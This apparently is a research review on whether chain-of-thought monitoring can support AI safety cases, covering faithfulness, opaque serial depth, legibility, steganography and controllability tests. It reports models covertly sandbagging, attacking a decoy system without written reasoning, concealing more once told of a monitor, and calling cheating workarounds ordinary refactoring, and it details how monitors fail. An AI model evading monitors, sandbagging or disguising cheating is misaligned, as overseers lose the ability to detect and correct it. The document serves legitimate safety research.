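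Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, the central claims depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's actual reasoning. Those included 3.1% that relied on this for safety, or to show that a system was safe enough to deploy. A safety case based on chain-of-thought monitoring seems to rely on the same assumption.

Barez and colleagues object to the claim that a chain of thought explains the model's decision, but they want developers to keep using chains of thought for monitoring. A safety case that relies on a monitor to stop the model at run time does not have to make the claim they object to, because an incomplete explanation can still contain the text that the monitor has to catch.

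### Computation and rationalisation

Schulz's reason for thinking such text will exist comes from *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). The paper distinguishes chain of thought as *computation*, which the model needs to reach its result, from chain of thought as *rationalisation*, which it does not need. In the second case, the model may already have its answer and write reasons for it afterwards.

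Most hint tests are about rationalisation. If a hint names option C, the model already has an answer, so it does not need to work one out or mention where it came from. Planning an escape from a server is different, because nobody has given the model a plan and it may have to work one out in writing. Similarly, if a model could use a hint only by doing a long calculation, one would expect the calculation to appear in its chain of thought, even if the model never said it was using a hint.

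Schulz reports that current models describe their reasoning steps faithfully when they depend on those steps, but warns that this may not remain true. Emmons and colleagues tested how well monitoring works when models are pushed to evade it. They found that models evaded the monitor more successfully as they received more help, and completely after enough training against it.

The distinction also has a gap, which the thyroid experiments of Bürger and colleagues showed. A model that depends on its chain of thought has to write down the work, but it doesn't have to mention every factor that slightly biases that work.

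Davies and Bearman, who do require faithfulness, list three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, not all of which threaten a safety case in the same way. If the model rationalises an answer it already had, for example, it did not need the chain of thought to reach that answer. If the answer is a harmful action, the claim that the model cannot cause the harm without its chain of thought is false, and would still be false if the text gave better reasons.

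A more serious possibility is that the model needs the extra computation that comes with producing tokens, but the tokens do not reflect what it is computing. The model may also hide its real reasoning in the choice or order of words. In either case, the model could use its chain of thought to work towards the harm without the monitor detecting anything suspicious.

A hint test would not reveal either problem. Testers check whether the written content matters by altering it and seeing whether the model's performance drops as it should. They look for hidden content by rewording the text while keeping its apparent meaning. If performance drops after the rewording, the exact wording probably carried information that an ordinary reader could not see. A developer who reports only a high score on hint tests therefore has not addressed the failures that would most damage the safety case.

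### Faithfulness without monitoring, and monitoring without faithfulness

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use two case studies to argue that evidence for faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa.

One of them concerns software security. DeepSeek-14B, a fairly small open model, analysed 200 pieces of code for exploitable flaws. Li and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside the model that accompanied identifying a flaw, and suppressed it on 59 of the tasks. The model's verdict changed in 15 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. In 13 of the 27 cases where the model had originally identified a flaw, its output no longer identified one. This is some evidence that what the model wrote about flaws was connected with what produced its answers, but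 it is not strong, because the *p*-values were 0.051 and 0.034 and the researchers could compare verdicts in only 36 of the 59 cases. Li and colleagues describe the experiment as relevant to faithfulness but not a full test of it.

Li and colleagues then had a jury of three OpenAI models grade the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Each juror saw the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 held-out cases, the jury's grade matched the human grade 42% of the time. Grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53% of the time. When they repeated the test with two larger models, the jury again did worse than this baseline. Across the three tested models, the jury graded only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

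In one case, DeepSeek-14B generated the claim that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its reserved memory. The jury unanimously accepted this claim. The claim was wrong because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character.

The jury had everything it needed to grade the analyses. An independent expert who received the same material agreed moderately well with the original human grades, while the jury agreed with them only slightly. So the monitor can fail even when nothing is wrong with the chain of thought. However, the researchers deliberately over-represented cases that monitors get wrong, so the 42% doesn't estimate how a monitor would do in ordinary use. When they counted only whether the jury separated correct analyses from the rest, it scored 66% against a baseline of 53%, although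 the difference was not statistically significant. Checking a subtle technical argument is also probably harder than noticing that a model plans to delete a test.

The other case study is a hint test in which DeepSeek-14B answered 398 questions with and without a statement that a professor endorsed a wrong option. Li and colleagues then gave 22 cases to GPT-5.4. In half of them, DeepSeek-14B had switched to the professor's answer. GPT-5.4 classified all 22 correctly.

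This result is weak evidence for chain-of-thought monitoring because the monitor also had the correct answers. The model's answer was wrong in every case where it had switched and right in every other case, so a rule that checked only whether the final answer was correct would also have scored 22 out of 22. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the monitor's accuracy extends down to about 85%.

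The monitor's success also did not show that the reasoning was faithful. About 73% of the chains of thought examined mentioned the professor, but a mention does not prove that the text describes how the professor's opinion affected the answer. To check this, Li and colleagues tried seven ways of finding a compact mechanism for the switch inside the model, and none worked. The mechanism may be spread across the model, or their methods may be too limited to find it, so they draw no conclusion about whether the text was faithful. They want researchers to state which links between the model's computation, its text and the monitor are tested and which are assumed.

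Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that a model's chain of thought can become less faithful and still be monitorable. They trained three small models to reason in fewer tokens and compared 15 trained versions with the originals. NSG, a measure of faithfulness, fell significantly in 11 of the 15. But in most versions, a monitor could still tell from the chain of thought when a user's preferences or a misleading medical cue had influenced the answer.

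NSG fell mainly because the models had become less consistent. The original Olmo model, for example, predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its chain of thought named glucose as the deciding factor. After one version of the training, it still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and its NSG on that dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. No explanation could make such an erratic model easy to predict, but a monitor could still notice that the model is deferring to a user.

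### What a safety case needs

To stop harm at run time, a developer needs the chain of thought to show the reasoning that makes the harm possible, but not every influence on the model's behaviour. Schulz even accepts some reasoning that does not appear there, provided the developer tests the model and finds that it cannot cause the harm with hidden reasoning alone.

This requirement is weaker than full faithfulness, but developers cannot use general faithfulness scores to show that a model meets it. A model could acknowledge nearly every hint about exam questions and still hide a plan to copy its own weights, while a model that never acknowledges the hints may be unable to plan an escape without writing the plan out. The developer has to test the harmful task itself, or a safe task that makes similar demands on the model's reasoning.

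The chain of thought still has to be faithful when even a slight influence can cause harm, as in subtle sabotage. The monitor would then need the text to disclose that influence, as Barez and colleagues' completeness criterion requires. Hint tests are useful evidence here because they measure whether a model reports an influence that it could easily leave out.

A trustworthiness argument also needs the stronger property, because it assumes that a bad motive would show in the chain of thought. The results on hints give little support for this assumption. Even the best of the 12 models Young tested failed to mention the hint in about a tenth of the cases where the hint had changed its answer.

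People investigating a failure also need the chain of thought to be faithful. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while the chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. If engineers believed the chain of thought, they would look for a fault in detection, when the fault was in classification.

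## Could the model do the dangerous thing without writing its reasoning down?

Premise 1 of the argument is that the model cannot cause the harm without its chain of thought. Evidence for it can come from the model's design, which limits how much the model can work out before it has to write something, or from tests in which the model attempts a task with its written reasoning blocked. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra can do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models, so a developer can no longer assume the premise holds just because a task is hard for people.

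### How much can a model work out before it writes?

In serial computation, each step needs the result of the one before. A transformer's number of layers limits how many such steps it can do in one forward pass, because it can send a result from a high layer back to a lower one only by writing a token. It can still do a huge amount of work in parallel. Later passes can look up intermediate results from earlier ones, but they can use them only in layers above the one that produced them, so this does not make the chain of dependent steps longer.

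Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through a step that people can read. They count length in simple operations with at most two inputs. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a computer can do them in three rounds by adding four pairs, then two pairs, then the last pair, so the depth is 3. For *n* numbers, it is about log₂ *n*.

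A network's depth is defined as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody has a practical way to find that circuit, so the researchers measure the one the network already uses, which gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound ranges from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. An upper bound suits a safety case because it may overstate how much serial work the model can do without writing it down, but will not understate it.

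Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

*L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width of the network (how many numbers it uses to represent each token), *S* is the number of tokens it is processing, and the brackets mean rounding up. A hypothetical model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling the width raises this only to 5,400, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 10,320.

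This is why ordinary scaling adds little depth. Developers have instead added serial computation by having models write longer chains of thought, which people can read. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years and that no open reasoning model has a depth above 17,000.

It is harder to tell from a model's computational depth whether it could do something dangerous without writing its reasoning down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result from complexity theory that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning a sequence of actions under uncertainty. But such results apply as problems grow without limit, so a model might still solve a particular planning problem in one pass if the problem is short or resembles something in the training data. The calculation also doesn't show which tasks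 the model can or cannot do with 11,662 operations.

### Designs that weaken the limit

The argument from design works only if the model must use readable text to carry a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. Several designs provide another way. In the table, *C* is the number of reasoning steps the model takes without writing text, and the formulas show how depth grows, not its exact value.

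| Design | How the model carries results forward | How depth grows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | It writes a token | *L* × (log *S* + log *d*) |
| Recurrent layers | A layer passes an internal state from one token to the next | (*L* + *S*) × log *d* |
| Looped transformer, or recurrent depth | Later layers feed back into earlier ones before the model writes a token | Depth of one loop × number of loops |
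| Continuous latent chain of thought | The model's last internal state becomes its next input, in place of a token | *L* × *C* × (log *S* + log *d*) |
| Persistent unreadable memory | The model stores internal states and uses them in later tasks | No limit from *L*, *S* or *d* |

If the imaginary 60-layer model ran all its layers twice before each token, its depth would be about 10,320. If it took 1,000 latent steps before answering, its depth would be about 5 million. Looping adds much less depth than a full switch to latent reasoning, but a developer can add more loops later.

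The figure also depends on what counts as readable. Engels and colleagues calculated the depth of DiffusionGemma, a Google model that produces a block of tokens together and refines it over many rounds. The model's upper bound is 1.1 times that of the corresponding standard Gemma model if people can read the intermediate states, and 28.6 times if they cannot.

Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that developers could apply before training. They count a step as readable if it produces text or other media that the model learned to imitate from human examples, unless developers have added new kinds of output or altered the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Under this rule, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if further training turns it into gibberish, so a low depth does not show that anyone can understand the text.

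A model can also get better at using the depth it has. Deng and colleagues, cited by Sheffield and colleagues, trained models to do several steps in a single forward pass instead of writing them out. This training doesn't change the depth, but the model needs less text for the same task. A developer who knows a model's depth therefore still has to test what it can do.

### Testing a model with its reasoning blocked

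Schulz names two ways in which a dangerous-capability test can give the wrong result when testers block the chain of thought.

Testers overstate what the model can do without written reasoning if they block the chain of thought but let the model reason in its answer. A model that has to explain a solution before giving it can use the explanation as working memory. Testers can prevent this by requiring an immediate short answer, such as a single number. But many dangerous tasks, such as writing a program that exploits a security flaw, do not have short answers. Testers then have to decide how much of the output is the task itself and how much is reasoning.

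Testers will underestimate the model's ability if they do not get its best performance. They might miss it because a model can benefit from extra tokens even when those tokens mean nothing. Schulz cites an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which models did better with an "empty" chain of thought made of filler tokens. Each filler token adds a forward pass, which lets the model do more work in parallel but does not let it carry out a longer chain of dependent steps.

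The effect is large enough to matter for current models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a LessWrong post, describes tests that added filler after each question, in the form of the numbers from 1 up to some limit. On a set of competition math problems with no chain of thought, Astra's accuracy was 77.1% without filler and about 12 points higher with 500 numbers. On a numerical test of strategic scheming, however, adding just ten numbers lowered its accuracy by about 14 points. Testers therefore have to try different amounts of filler on each task and use the best result.

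The other reason is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Blocking the chain of thought makes sandbagging harder to detect because the model can no longer reveal its intention there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that it is difficult to tell sandbagging from a lack of ability by looking at actions alone. Schulz wrote in 2025 that researchers had proposed ways to prevent sandbagging but had not yet validated them.

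In a safety case, understating what the model can do without writing its reasoning down is a worse error than overstating it, because it leaves the developer relying on a monitor to find reasoning that the model never has to write. Overstating it may lead the developer to reject a sound argument or add unnecessary safeguards.

### What models can do without a chain of thought

Researchers often summarise these tests as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing. Task length is how long the task takes skilled people, not how long the model computes. A model with a 30-minute horizon without a chain of thought has an even chance of immediately giving the right answer to a problem that takes a skilled person half an hour.

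*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to frontier models in June. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from less than a minute to about an hour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, then used competition math problems to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

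The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure. But OpenAI saw the same change in its own tests, and reports that the set of tasks Astra can do without a chain of thought is "greatly expanded compared to prior models". Some of these tasks require an immediate numerical answer, so Astra was not simply moving its reasoning into the answer. OpenAI has no plans to offer users a setting that turns reasoning off.

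Researchers on LessWrong ran Astra on 37 benchmarks from *Think Fast* but had trouble calculating a time horizon because many of the tasks were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. Using only the real short-answer results, they estimated a horizon of 2.5 hours, with a confidence interval that started at 13 minutes and had no meaningful upper bound. When they added 10 imaginary benchmarks with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour.

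One commenter objected that nothing in the data justified this assumption. The commenter thought Astra might succeed on about half of new tasks lasting two to four hours, and preferred to conclude only that the horizon was probably "somewhere north of 8 minutes". The researchers agreed that they needed longer tasks. Their estimate of up to an hour depends on results they assumed, but the evidence that Astra is better than GPT-5.5 doesn't depend on those results, because Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 benchmarks.

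Astra's improvement was uneven across tasks. It scored 100% on a task that requires up to ten successive lookups, where GPT-5.5 scored 63%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, accuracy rose from 1% to 55%. But Astra solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which people usually solve through many deductions that build on one another. A single horizon does not show these differences, and a developer cannot tell from a math score whether planning an attack is more like the lookup task or more like sudoku.

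A safety case also needs a stricter threshold than an even chance of success, because a developer who wants to show that a model cannot do something needs to know where it almost never succeeds. If a model has a 1% chance of causing harm on each attempt, and a thousand copies try, about ten will succeed. With the imaginary benchmarks included, the researchers' curve puts Astra at 80% success on tasks of about a minute and a half and 50% at about 19 minutes. If the curve continued the same way, success would still be about 20% at four hours. No real test supports the curve at that length, but it shows how far past the published horizon a model might still sometimes succeed.

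### Does Astra reason in loops?

The dispute over what caused this jump is mostly about recurrent depth. Understanding AI, a newsletter, states as fact that OpenAI introduced the technique with Astra. It explains that a developer would want the technique because a model that runs 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as a model with 200 layers, but needs less memory and is cheaper to run. Davies and Bearman more cautiously attribute the claim about Astra to media reports and note that OpenAI "has not categorically confirmed" it.

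OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the reports in September by writing that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If this is accurate and his definition of depth is similar to the researchers', it rules out very long reasoning in the models' internal states. It doesn't show whether Astra uses loops, because 60 layers run twice have about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers.

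OpenAI also says in the system card that it is "quite confident" architectural changes did not cause Astra's improved control over its chain of thought. That statement does not cover what Astra can do without a chain of thought. OpenAI found that the two abilities rose together, and it is still investigating why Astra's control improved.

Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth explaining a significant part of Astra's lower monitorability. They point out that GPT-4 may be the wrong baseline. If OpenAI's best models just before Astra were no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They think even a doubling of depth would be equivalent to years of growth under the standard design.

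Understanding AI suggests that smarter models may also naturally write less down. Astra's math horizon was more than eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, while its depth was probably at most three times as great. These figures do not show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how much a given increase in depth should lengthen the horizon. A direct test would compare two versions of the model trained in the same way, one with loops and one without, but outsiders do not have the access to run it.

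For a safety case about Astra itself, the cause matters less than the measured ability, but it matters more for later models. Critics of looping fear that OpenAI or its competitors will use it more heavily because it works. Three former OpenAI safety researchers wrote in a joint letter that developers should not proceed with changes that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety. OpenAI had dismissed the three around the start of October for reasons they dispute. Some designs let the number of loops vary while the model is in use, so a developer using one would have to run its tests at the highest number it permits and make that number a condition of the safety case.

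### When the model is an agent

Most of these measurements concern single answers, and the UK AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. An agent may take hundreds of actions, and it can read much of what it has already written. If it cannot work through a problem in its chain of thought, it may be able to do so in a code comment, a file of notes or a message to another agent.

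Text of this kind does not increase opaque serial depth as Sheffield and colleagues define it, because people can read it. Their calculation also excludes the computers an agent uses, so an agent with low depth can write a short program that runs for a very long series of steps. Low depth therefore means that the agent's own long reasoning must pass through readable text somewhere, but not necessarily through the chain of thought.

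How a developer should test such an agent depends on what the monitor reads. If the monitor reads only the chain of thought, the test should leave the agent its notes and tools, because the agent could use them unobserved in deployment. If the monitor also reads the notes, commands and results, the developer can treat them as part of the written reasoning and restrict them in the test. Reasoning outside the chain of thought, the first of Schulz's errors, makes the test misleading only if the monitor would see that reasoning in deployment.

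Another commenter on the LessWrong post worried that Astra could do several minutes' worth of hidden planning any number of times during a long task. An agent built on a standard or modestly looped transformer cannot keep extending one hidden chain of reasoning. It has to write down a conclusion, act on it or work it out again. But an action can serve as a record, since an agent that has copied a file can see the copy and decide what to do next without remembering a plan.

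An attack that lasts a week might therefore consist entirely of decisions that each take a person two minutes. The task's total length matters for premise 1 only if some part requires more dependent reasoning than the model can do before it writes. The agent may not have to make the plan, since a user, a web page or another agent could supply it. OpenAI ran its sabotage tests both with and without step-by-step instructions, and a test of the agent without a chain of thought should do the same.

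For an agent, the developer would have to show that the model almost always fails at the harmful task without a chain of thought, even when it has a plan and every tool, note and memory that the monitor does not read. How often it must fail depends on how many chances the agent will get in deployment.

In a test, Astra carried out one kind of attack without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI told it to break into a decoy storage system, and in one version added that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. In some of the successful attacks in that version, Astra wrote no chain of thought and only issued commands. Premise 1 is therefore false for this kind of attack. The result is still compatible with Google DeepMind's version of the premise, which requires written planning only for harm that escapes detection, because a monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every successful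 attack. The monitor could catch them because breaking into the decoy was conspicuous.

A monitor has less evidence to work with when harmful actions look like ordinary work or honest mistakes. OpenAI infers from its tests that the risk of Astra evading a monitor may be largely confined to harmful tasks that do not require a chain of thought. That category is larger for Astra than for earlier models. The risk may also extend beyond it, since Bürger and colleagues found that a model can need its chain of thought for a task and still leave out the part that a monitor is looking for.

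## Could the text be unreadable or deliberately misleading?

Premise 2 requires the reasoning behind a harm to appear in the chain of thought in a form a monitor can understand. A model that has to write its reasoning down could still violate this premise. Its language could drift so far from ordinary English that nobody can follow it. It could use encoded reasoning, writing normal-looking text whose exact wording carries other reasoning. Or it could know that someone reads its chain of thought and choose what to write accordingly.

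Drift is the easiest of these to handle because anyone who reads the text can see it. A monitor can flag passages it can't interpret, and the developer can stop the model. This works only while such passages are rare, because a monitor that flags half of a model's reasoning isn't useful. Encoded reasoning does more damage to the safety case. The text looks harmless, so the monitor passes it, and a clean chain of thought is no longer evidence that the model's reasoning is harmless.

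If a model shapes its text for a reader, the chain of thought may be informative in ordinary use and change only when the model has something to hide. A long record of readable, honest reasoning would then not show how the model reasons in the situations the safety case is about. The tests behind the other premises would also be less reliable, since developers read the chain of thought to check whether a model is trying its best.

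### Rating how readable the text is

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), which Davies and Bearman cite, Schoen and colleagues observed frontier reasoning models using words in ways that human readers find unnatural. Such passages are easy to spot, but a few examples do not show how common the problem is or whether it is getting worse.

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a legibility rating. A language model grades each chain of thought from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). It judges whether a person who knows the user's language could follow the reasoning without outside help, and ignores whether the reasoning is correct or faithful. The developer calibrates the grader against human ratings, then reports the mean score for several kinds of task, using only tasks that the model solved. Failed attempts are presumably excluded because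 unclear text in them may only reflect muddled reasoning. When the model succeeds, unclear text suggests that it could use reasoning its readers could not follow.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports ratings for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 on difficult tasks. All four scored above 99%, and no chain of thought fell below level 2, the middle of the scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the grading and might have favored its own writing, so the researchers repeated the ratings with Gemini 2.5 Flash and got similar results. This was a limited check because Flash belongs to the same family and was one of the four models tested.

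Google DeepMind's findings for Gemini 4 Argon, a year later, were more mixed. Google's safety and security report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted by Davies and Bearman, calls Argon's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models" but its chain of thought "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". "Spontaneous" presumably limits the claim to what Argon writes when it has no reason to hide anything. The blogger thezvi, in a post also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, summarises the report as finding that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that Argon can often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when it has a motive, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. A legibility rating from ordinary use would not reveal that ability.

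GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to read than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In results published in OpenAI's system card for Astra, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model writes in a more compressed style and more often uses phrases with no clear meaning, though the institute could generally understand the text. It expects that context would explain some of these phrases, such as terms from OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, but not all. A monitor with a glossary might therefore understand more than a legibility rating indicates, since readers get no outside help under the rubric.

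The institute rated the legibility of single exchanges, but it has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible in the later steps of a longer task, when an agent may do its most consequential work. A developer who relies on legibility should rate text from late in long runs. The developer should also report the worst passages as well as the mean, because one unreadable passage in a thousand could contain the whole plan and hardly change the average.

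### Testing for a hidden layer

Encoded reasoning would get a perfect legibility rating because the visible text makes sense. Researchers look for it with the paraphrase test, the rewording test mentioned in connection with faithfulness. The model has to answer from a reworded version of its own chain of thought, and Davies and Bearman treat a drop in accuracy as a sign of hidden content.

Suppose a model solves 50% of a set of problems with no chain of thought, 80% with its own, and 60% with a reworded version. The chain of thought raises accuracy by 30 percentage points, and rewording it removes 20 of them.

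A drop in performance after paraphrasing does not prove that the model was hiding a plan. The paraphrase may have left out a step or garbled a number, so researchers have to check it for lost content before they suspect a code. The model may also perform worse when it works from prose unlike its own. Even a real code might be only a private shorthand for keeping track of a calculation, and researchers can't tell from this test what the wording encoded.

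If performance does not drop after the chain of thought is reworded, the original text may still have contained a hidden code. Rewording would make no difference if the model could have answered without any chain of thought, so the test is informative only for problems where the model needs its written reasoning. The rewording might also preserve the feature that carries the code. And a model that doesn't encode information when it solves ordinary problems may still be able to when it has a reason to.

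OpenAI tested Astra for the ability more directly. It gave the model a software engineering task and a math problem to solve in secret, and told it to leave the numerical answer in its work without a monitor noticing. OpenAI chose problems that Astra needs written reasoning to solve, and they normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them as side tasks, but a monitor that read its reasoning and actions noticed every time. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always failed some of the problems as side tasks, although it had a high success rate on the same problems otherwise.

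OpenAI concludes that Astra cannot reason steganographically, that is, hide reasoning it depends on inside ordinary text about something else. OpenAI puts this more cautiously in its safety overview: "We have not seen evidence of steganographic CoT reasoning".

The cautious wording fits the evidence better. OpenAI told the monitor to look for reasoning about an irrelevant math task, while a monitor in deployment does not know what a model might be hiding. Since every problem needed at least 1,000 tokens, the test also reveals little about whether Astra could hide much shorter reasoning. Still, the test is closer to what a safety case needs than a paraphrase test on ordinary problems, because Astra's task required written reasoning and Astra was told to conceal that reasoning.

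A developer can also argue that a new model is unlikely to encode its reasoning because it resembles older ones. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) lists its evidence against encoded reasoning under the heading of Claude Opus 4's continuity with past models. This argument depends on how closely the models resemble each other, and a related ability has since changed sharply from one OpenAI model to the next.

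### Measuring control over the chain of thought

That ability is CoT controllability, or how often a model succeeds in altering its chain of thought as instructed while still doing the task. The usual measure is CoT-Control, a benchmark released in March 2026 and described in OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words connected with the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. Some problems are exam questions, and others involve using software tools or repairing code. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

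None of these instructions would hide bad behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that an ideal test would check whether models that pursue bad goals of their own accord can keep those goals out of their reasoning. CoT-Control is a practical substitute, based on the idea that a model that cannot keep its reasoning in lowercase would probably also struggle to keep a plan out of it. Of the three instructions above, avoiding certain words comes closest to what a model hiding a plan would have to do.

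The first results were reassuring, with thirteen reasoning models scoring between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it, so they had evidently understood it. Larger open models had somewhat more control, but control declined with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning. One small Olmo model lost more than nine-tenths of its score during this training.

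The researchers also tried to raise the scores. Telling models that they were being monitored or evaluated increased control slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but the gains transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction. OpenAI judged that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time, and committed to reporting it for future frontier models as an early warning.

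Six months later, OpenAI reported a large increase. Long chains of thought are harder to control, so a model can score higher just by writing less. OpenAI therefore compared its models on chains of thought of similar length. Among those between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied with the instruction in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. The increase appeared in all three sets of exam questions and for all eight types of instruction. Astra's control also grew during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what researchers had seen in earlier models. These percentages can't be compared with the range from March, which included chains of thought of other lengths.

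In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute also found a rise in control, with Astra following the constraint on 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol on 48%, but control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning. Other developers' models have not changed as much. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic reported slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Mythos Preview with the most effective prompt, and Google DeepMind found no increase in control from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for length.

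### What control lets a model hide

Two examples that OpenAI published show why a high score can mean very different things for a monitor. In one, Astra had to solve a physics problem while alternating between capital and lowercase letters. It did so without a mistake, and its calculation was ugly but complete. Astra had controlled the style of its reasoning without hiding any of the content, so a monitor could have followed every step.

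In the other example, the models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything except the question. GPT-5.6 Sol immediately wrote that it might be William Clark, Ronald Reagan's interior secretary. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. A reader could not learn from Astra's chain of thought how it reached that answer. But the chain of thought need not have contained a code, because a model can recall a name without writing anything down.

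Control is therefore most dangerous on tasks that a model can do without a chain of thought, because a model with enough control can then write whatever it likes. If a task needs written reasoning, the model has to include the real work somewhere in the text, and in the test with the secret math problems Astra could not hide that work. In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra evaded a monitor less often when it reasoned for longer, apparently because it had more chances to mention what it was doing. A developer could use this pattern in a safety case by showing that the harm takes much more reasoning than the model can control. Bürger and colleagues' results still apply, though, since the part of the reasoning that matters may be much shorter than the whole.

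A chain of thought can also mislead when the model is not deliberately controlling it. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, whereas Astra often described similar workarounds as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI considers this consistent with motivated reasoning and not necessarily a sign of deliberate concealment. In either case, the monitor has to recognise the cheating from a euphemistic description.

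### From "can" to "would"

A low controllability score lets a developer leave the model's motives out of the argument. If a model cannot shape its chain of thought even when someone asks it to, the developer does not need to establish whether it has a motive to do so. The same reasoning applies to a malicious user who tells the model to hide what it is doing.

However, the developer has to be sure that the score reflects inability. In OpenAI's physics example, GPT-5.5 Thinking spent much of its chain of thought discussing how, or whether, to obey the strange instruction, so some of its failures may have come from reluctance. A model could also fail on purpose if it understood why people were testing it. Models in the March study scored slightly higher when researchers told them about the evaluation, which is some evidence that they were not doing this. The instructions in CoT-Control are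 also a narrow sample, which OpenAI says could make the benchmark overstate or understate control. Even if a model truly could not control the text on request, training could still have made its reasoning less revealing.

If a model has a high controllability score, the developer must show that it would not conceal its reasoning. The score alone does not show that the model hides anything. Davies and Bearman regard controllability as a likely prerequisite for actively making a chain of thought unfaithful, but they point out that the model would also have to use this ability deliberately, without spoiling its performance on the task, and that it might not do so. The developer's claim is about the model's dispositions, so a control argument that was supposed to work for an untrustworthy model now depends partly on trusting the model.

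Tests of Astra give OpenAI reason to doubt that a monitor reading the model's chain of thought would catch sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A sandbagging monitor then read the chains of thought for questions that the models had previously got right and now got wrong. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. On a software engineering benchmark, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

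This shows that Astra can hide sandbagging on request. OpenAI also tried telling it that someone was monitoring its reasoning, without instructing it to evade the monitor, and saw no sign that it concealed more. But when Astra received a similar notice in the attack on a decoy storage system, it wrote much less, and a monitor that read only its chain of thought caught fewer of the attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to hide them. Knowing about the monitor did not lead GPT-5.6 Sol to try to evade it.

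Astra sometimes conceals its reasoning without being told to, and nobody has explain​ed why the notice mattered in one test and not in the other. OpenAI had told Astra to misbehave in both tests, so the results are evidence about what Astra does once it has a task that a monitor would object to. They do not show how often it would take on such a task by itself.

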